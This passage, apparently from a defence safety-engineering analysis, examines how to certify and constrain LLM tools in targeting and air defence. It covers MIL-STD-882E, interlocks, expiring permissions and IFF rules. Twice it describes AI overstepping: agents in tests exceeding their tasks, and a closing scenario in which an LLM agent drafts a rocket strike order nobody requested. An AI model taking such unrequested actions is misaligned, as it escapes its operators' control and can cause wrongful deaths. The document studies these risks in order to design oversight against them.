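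| 4. Influential | Safety-related information that people use in decisions, where no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | Summarises road conditions for a convoy |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing hazardous, and no safety information | Formats a leave roster |

The standard uses "semi-autonomous" for software that acts by itself while something else can still stop it, which is closer to what the directive calls "operator-supervised" than to what the directive calls "semi-autonomous."

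A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Nearly any wrongful strike would qualify. So would Kuwait's shootdown of three F-15Es, which killed nobody but cost nearly $250 million by an estimate in New Lines Magazine. When a mishap could be catastrophic, software in the first two categories needs in-depth safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. Category 3 software needs all of this except the code analysis. Even "influential" software needs in-depth testing and analysis of its requirements and architecture. If the directive does not cover an advisory tool, it does not require any of this work for that tool.

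The standard's "influential" category seems a poor fit for advice that could lead to a death, because it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses for less serious mishaps. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical", and software that supplies it for critical decisions belongs in Category 3 if the system has several independent safeguards. An officer who has read only the tool's own summary is hardly an independent safeguard. The standard has no obvious category for a tool with no other check, although Category 2 may be the closest because it includes some displays whose failure would allow a mishap. The standard is also not entirely consistent, since it sets out tasks for "influential" software with catastrophic consequences.

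Code analysis reveals little about an LLM, so a programme could not usefully complete all the Category 1 work. The standard partly provides for this. If the tasks for the most critical software are incomplete, the programme manager must record a high risk, and then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts it. The tool could therefore still go ahead, but someone would have to formally accept the risk.

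The standard binds a contractor only if the contract requires it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, explain that a Pentagon instruction directs lead engineers to apply its methods, and that a 2023 change added civilian harm to its text. They also list AI-enabled targeting tools among the areas where engineering can reduce such harm. A programme office could still buy a planning tool as ordinary office software and leave the standard out of the contract. By contrast, the UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* expressly covers decision-support tools that develop courses of action.

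The standard also needs work. In an Army safety office briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) judged current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, not all necessarily about AI, and described plans for a possible successor. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the 2023 change as the current version. But the Pentagon could apply the standard's control categories to LLM tools now, because the categories depend on what software can do, not on how engineers built it.

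### The price of holding fire

Every safeguard that prevents a wrongful shot may also prevent a necessary one. Mutuel counts failing to give a command as one way to create a hazard, alongside giving it, giving it at the wrong time and continuing it for the wrong length of time. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from intercepting a Scud that then killed 28 Americans in a barracks, according to a report by congressional auditors quoted by The Register (2004). On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed at least four American soldiers and wounded 18 at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, according to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Iranian Drone Strike Kills US Soldiers in Kuwait* (2026). Excessive caution did not cause the Dhahran failure, and there is no sign that it caused the one at Port Shuaiba, but both show that people can die when a defense misses a threat.

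Let $p$ be the probability that a track is a real missile, $L_m$ the number of people it would be expected to kill if it got through, and $L_f$ the number who would die if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft. If interceptors always hit, firing saves more lives than it costs when

$$pL_m > (1-p)L_f \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{L_f}{L_f+L_m}$$

With two people in the aircraft and a missile certain to kill 28, the threshold is $2/30$, or about 7 per cent, so the crew should fire even at a track that is probably friendly. But most missiles do not hit a full barracks. If one in 20 does, $L_m$ falls to 1.4 and the threshold rises to 59 per cent.

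Waiting ten minutes for another image before a planned strike on a building usually causes no deaths. $L_m$ is then close to zero, so the officer should be almost certain before approving the strike. Safeguards that could cripple a missile defence may therefore do little harm in a headquarters, unless the target is about to attack.

### Limiting what the software can set in motion

MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards by effectiveness, with designing the hazard out first and procedures and training last. Engineers can design out most of the risk of an uncommanded engagement by separating the authority to propose an engagement from the authority to fire. The Patriot's semi-automatic mode does this inside the truck, and in 2003 the Air Force did it at a higher level by requiring permission for every shot. After that, Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in the campaign, but no more ballistic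 missiles came either, so this is weak evidence that the rule worked. The rule could also have severely weakened missile defense, since Hawley and colleagues point out that in both wars with Iraq, Patriots successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators only monitored.

In a headquarters, separation means that the tool's account can draft orders but not send them, so the tool cannot order a strike by itself. Separation protects much less against wrong proposals, because people in experiments approved many of them. It also delays orders by the minutes an officer needs to decide.

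An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. After the Tornado's loss, commanders used the launchers' standby setting as an interlock, but by Hawley's account, taking the launchers out of standby also released whatever engagement was waiting. A better interlock would permit an engagement of one named target only. For a command tool, the launcher could reject any order that lacks a code from a separate device held by the approving officer. Such a check has few states, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model. But a broken device or a jammed link would also block a legitimate order, so a missile-defence crew might need an override that a planning staff could do without.

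Permissions that expire limit the harm from decisions that people have forgotten. The Air Force's permission for each shot was an extreme version, since it lapsed after one use. If the batteries' automatic mode had also lapsed after each alert, the order to bring the launchers to ready might have been harmless, at least on Hawley's account. That is only a guess, and there seems to be no published test of expiring permissions in air defence. Suppose that an agent needs permission to task drones for ten hours in a 30-day month. If the permission lapses after each task, it is active for only

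$$\frac{10}{720} \approx 1.4\%$$

of the month. The risk would probably fall by much less than that suggests, because agents in tests overstepped while they were working on a task, which is when the permission would be active. The cost falls on anyone who needs the tool just after the permission lapses. For a battery under missile attack, that could be fatal.

### Questioning the target

A rule to hold fire when identification is lost or contradictory would reverse the instruction in the Navy's 1991 manual that crews short of time should assume an unidentified contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew that waited after a jet's symbol changed to a missile is an encouraging precedent, although it had more time than most crews. Brookings describes a related idea from the analyst Larry Lewis, "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed system accepts the risk of being hit while it gets a better look.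 This is sensible for an expendable drone but not for a battery that protects a barracks.

A rule to hold fire whenever a target doesn't answer an IFF query would end missile defence, because enemy missiles never answer. A rule that applies only when a reply has disappeared is more practical, but it might not have saved the Tornado, which may never have answered a query during its mission. An enemy who learned the rule could also trigger it by creating contradictions on purpose. A planning staff can usually adopt a stricter version, in which the process stops if any two records disagree about what is at the target and a person has to resolve the disagreement.

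A second source helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. The two Patriot batteries that agreed about the F/A-18 did not meet this condition. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems in 2003 lacked the links and the track-matching ability to share a reliable picture. It recommended safe return corridors, so that an aircraft's position would give crews evidence that it was friendly even if its transponder had failed. The U.S. Army added satellite radio to connect Patriot battalions with higher command. There is little evidence on how much such links help. Fratricides were still too frequent in the Army's 2006 test of its changes to the Patriot, but that test did not isolate the effect of better links.

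The cost is easier to estimate. Suppose that two independent sensors each recognise 95 per cent of real missiles and each mistake one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile. If the crew fires only when both agree, wrongful shots fall to one aircraft in 10,000, but the share of missiles engaged also falls to

$$0.95^2 \approx 90\%$$

so missed threats roughly double. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, warn of a similar danger, in which two AI aids disagree and a threat gets through. In a headquarters, a second model that reads the same reports does not count as an independent source, but a new image or a call to the nearest unit does.

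### Testing, reporting and rehearsing

The Army's user test of one new version of the Patriot's software ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. It ended with a second round of regression testing, which checks whether changes have broken something that used to work. Retesting can find serious problems, as the 2006 test did, but Hawley reports that the people who requested the release of the software tested in 2006 mostly ignored them.

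Eight months is too long for a model that its supplier updates every few months, but faster tests exist. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 prompts based on military doctrine to 21 commercial models and found critical gaps. A programme office could run a test like this after every update. Even a model with a perfect score could have an error rate of $3/519$, or about 0.6 per cent, and a model that answers questions about the rules correctly may still break them when it can use tools. The U.S. Air Force's rules for one test centre require staff to assess and accept a system's risks again after any modification, which is a sensible minimum. Retesting delays updates, and a late update can also kill people. Specialists had already written a patch for the fault behind the Dhahran deaths when they occurred.

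Near-miss reports from Jordan could have warned the Patriot crews in Kuwait about false tracks. But reports are useful only if someone is required to act on them, and the Army did not pass on years of test evidence of wrong classifications. Near misses are easier to record in command tools with an interlock, because engineers can log every order the interlock refuses. Reporting does not directly cause crews to miss threats, but it may make them hesitate over a real one. Cruz and colleagues treat operators' distrust of AI as a hazard in itself.

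The Navy had a code word for possible friendly fire on the night the Gettysburg fired, but the order to stop still came late. According to an Army briefing reported by Government Executive, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air after training mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. This is indirect evidence for rehearsing cease-fires, but there seem to be no published figures on whether rehearsal makes them faster in combat.

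A cease-fire after launch also requires a weapon that can abort. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) records that the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm called for safety reviews to include features such as a planned abort after launch. A headquarters could rehearse a cease-fire by cancelling an exercise order after sending it and timing how long the last recipient takes to confirm. In air defence, a mistaken cease-fire, or a false one sent by the enemy, could let a real missile through.

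### One strike order from a mislabelled track

Suppose a friendly helicopter answers IFF queries for twenty minutes before its transponder fails. An air-defence computer mislabels the helicopter's track as an enemy drone, and the helicopter lands beside a farm for repairs. An officer then asks an LLM agent to summarise enemy drone activity. The agent's summary matches the database, including the wrong label, and reports that an enemy drone team is operating from the farm. The agent also drafts an order for a rocket strike, which nobody requested.

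If the agent has permission to send the order and the launcher accepts it, the engagement is uncommanded. If an officer approves the draft, the engagement is unintended, but a person has ordered it. The safeguards work differently in the two cases.

| Safeguard | Agent sends the order | Officer approves the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Separate authority to fire | Stops it | Stops it only if the officer spots the error |
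| Interlock | Stops it | Does not stop it, because the approval is genuine |
| Expiring permission | Stops it only if the permission has lapsed | Does not stop it |
| Hold fire on lost identification | Stops it if the launcher's software checks the IFF history | Stops it if somebody checks the IFF history and not just the summary |
| Second independent source | Stops it if the launcher requires confirmation | Probably stops it if the source is a new image |
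| Retesting the model | Makes the unrequested step less likely | Does not correct the label |
| Near-miss reports | Help only if an earlier report led to a repair | Help only if an earlier report led to a repair |
| Rehearsed cease-fire | Stops it only if somebody notices in time | Stops it only if somebody notices in time |

The approved draft is harder to stop. Suppose that 100 drafts like this reach officers, who catch 40 of them by reading carefully, and that there is no rule about lost identification. The other 60 strikes go ahead. If officers must also look at a new image first, and it reveals the helicopter in 80 per cent of cases, the number falls to

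$$60 \times 0.2 = 12$$

If the only second source is another model's summary of the same track, the figure stays close to 60. Waiting for the new image might also give a drone team time to launch, if the farm really did hold one. The interlock would not block any of the 12 remaining strikes, because an authorized officer had approved them.
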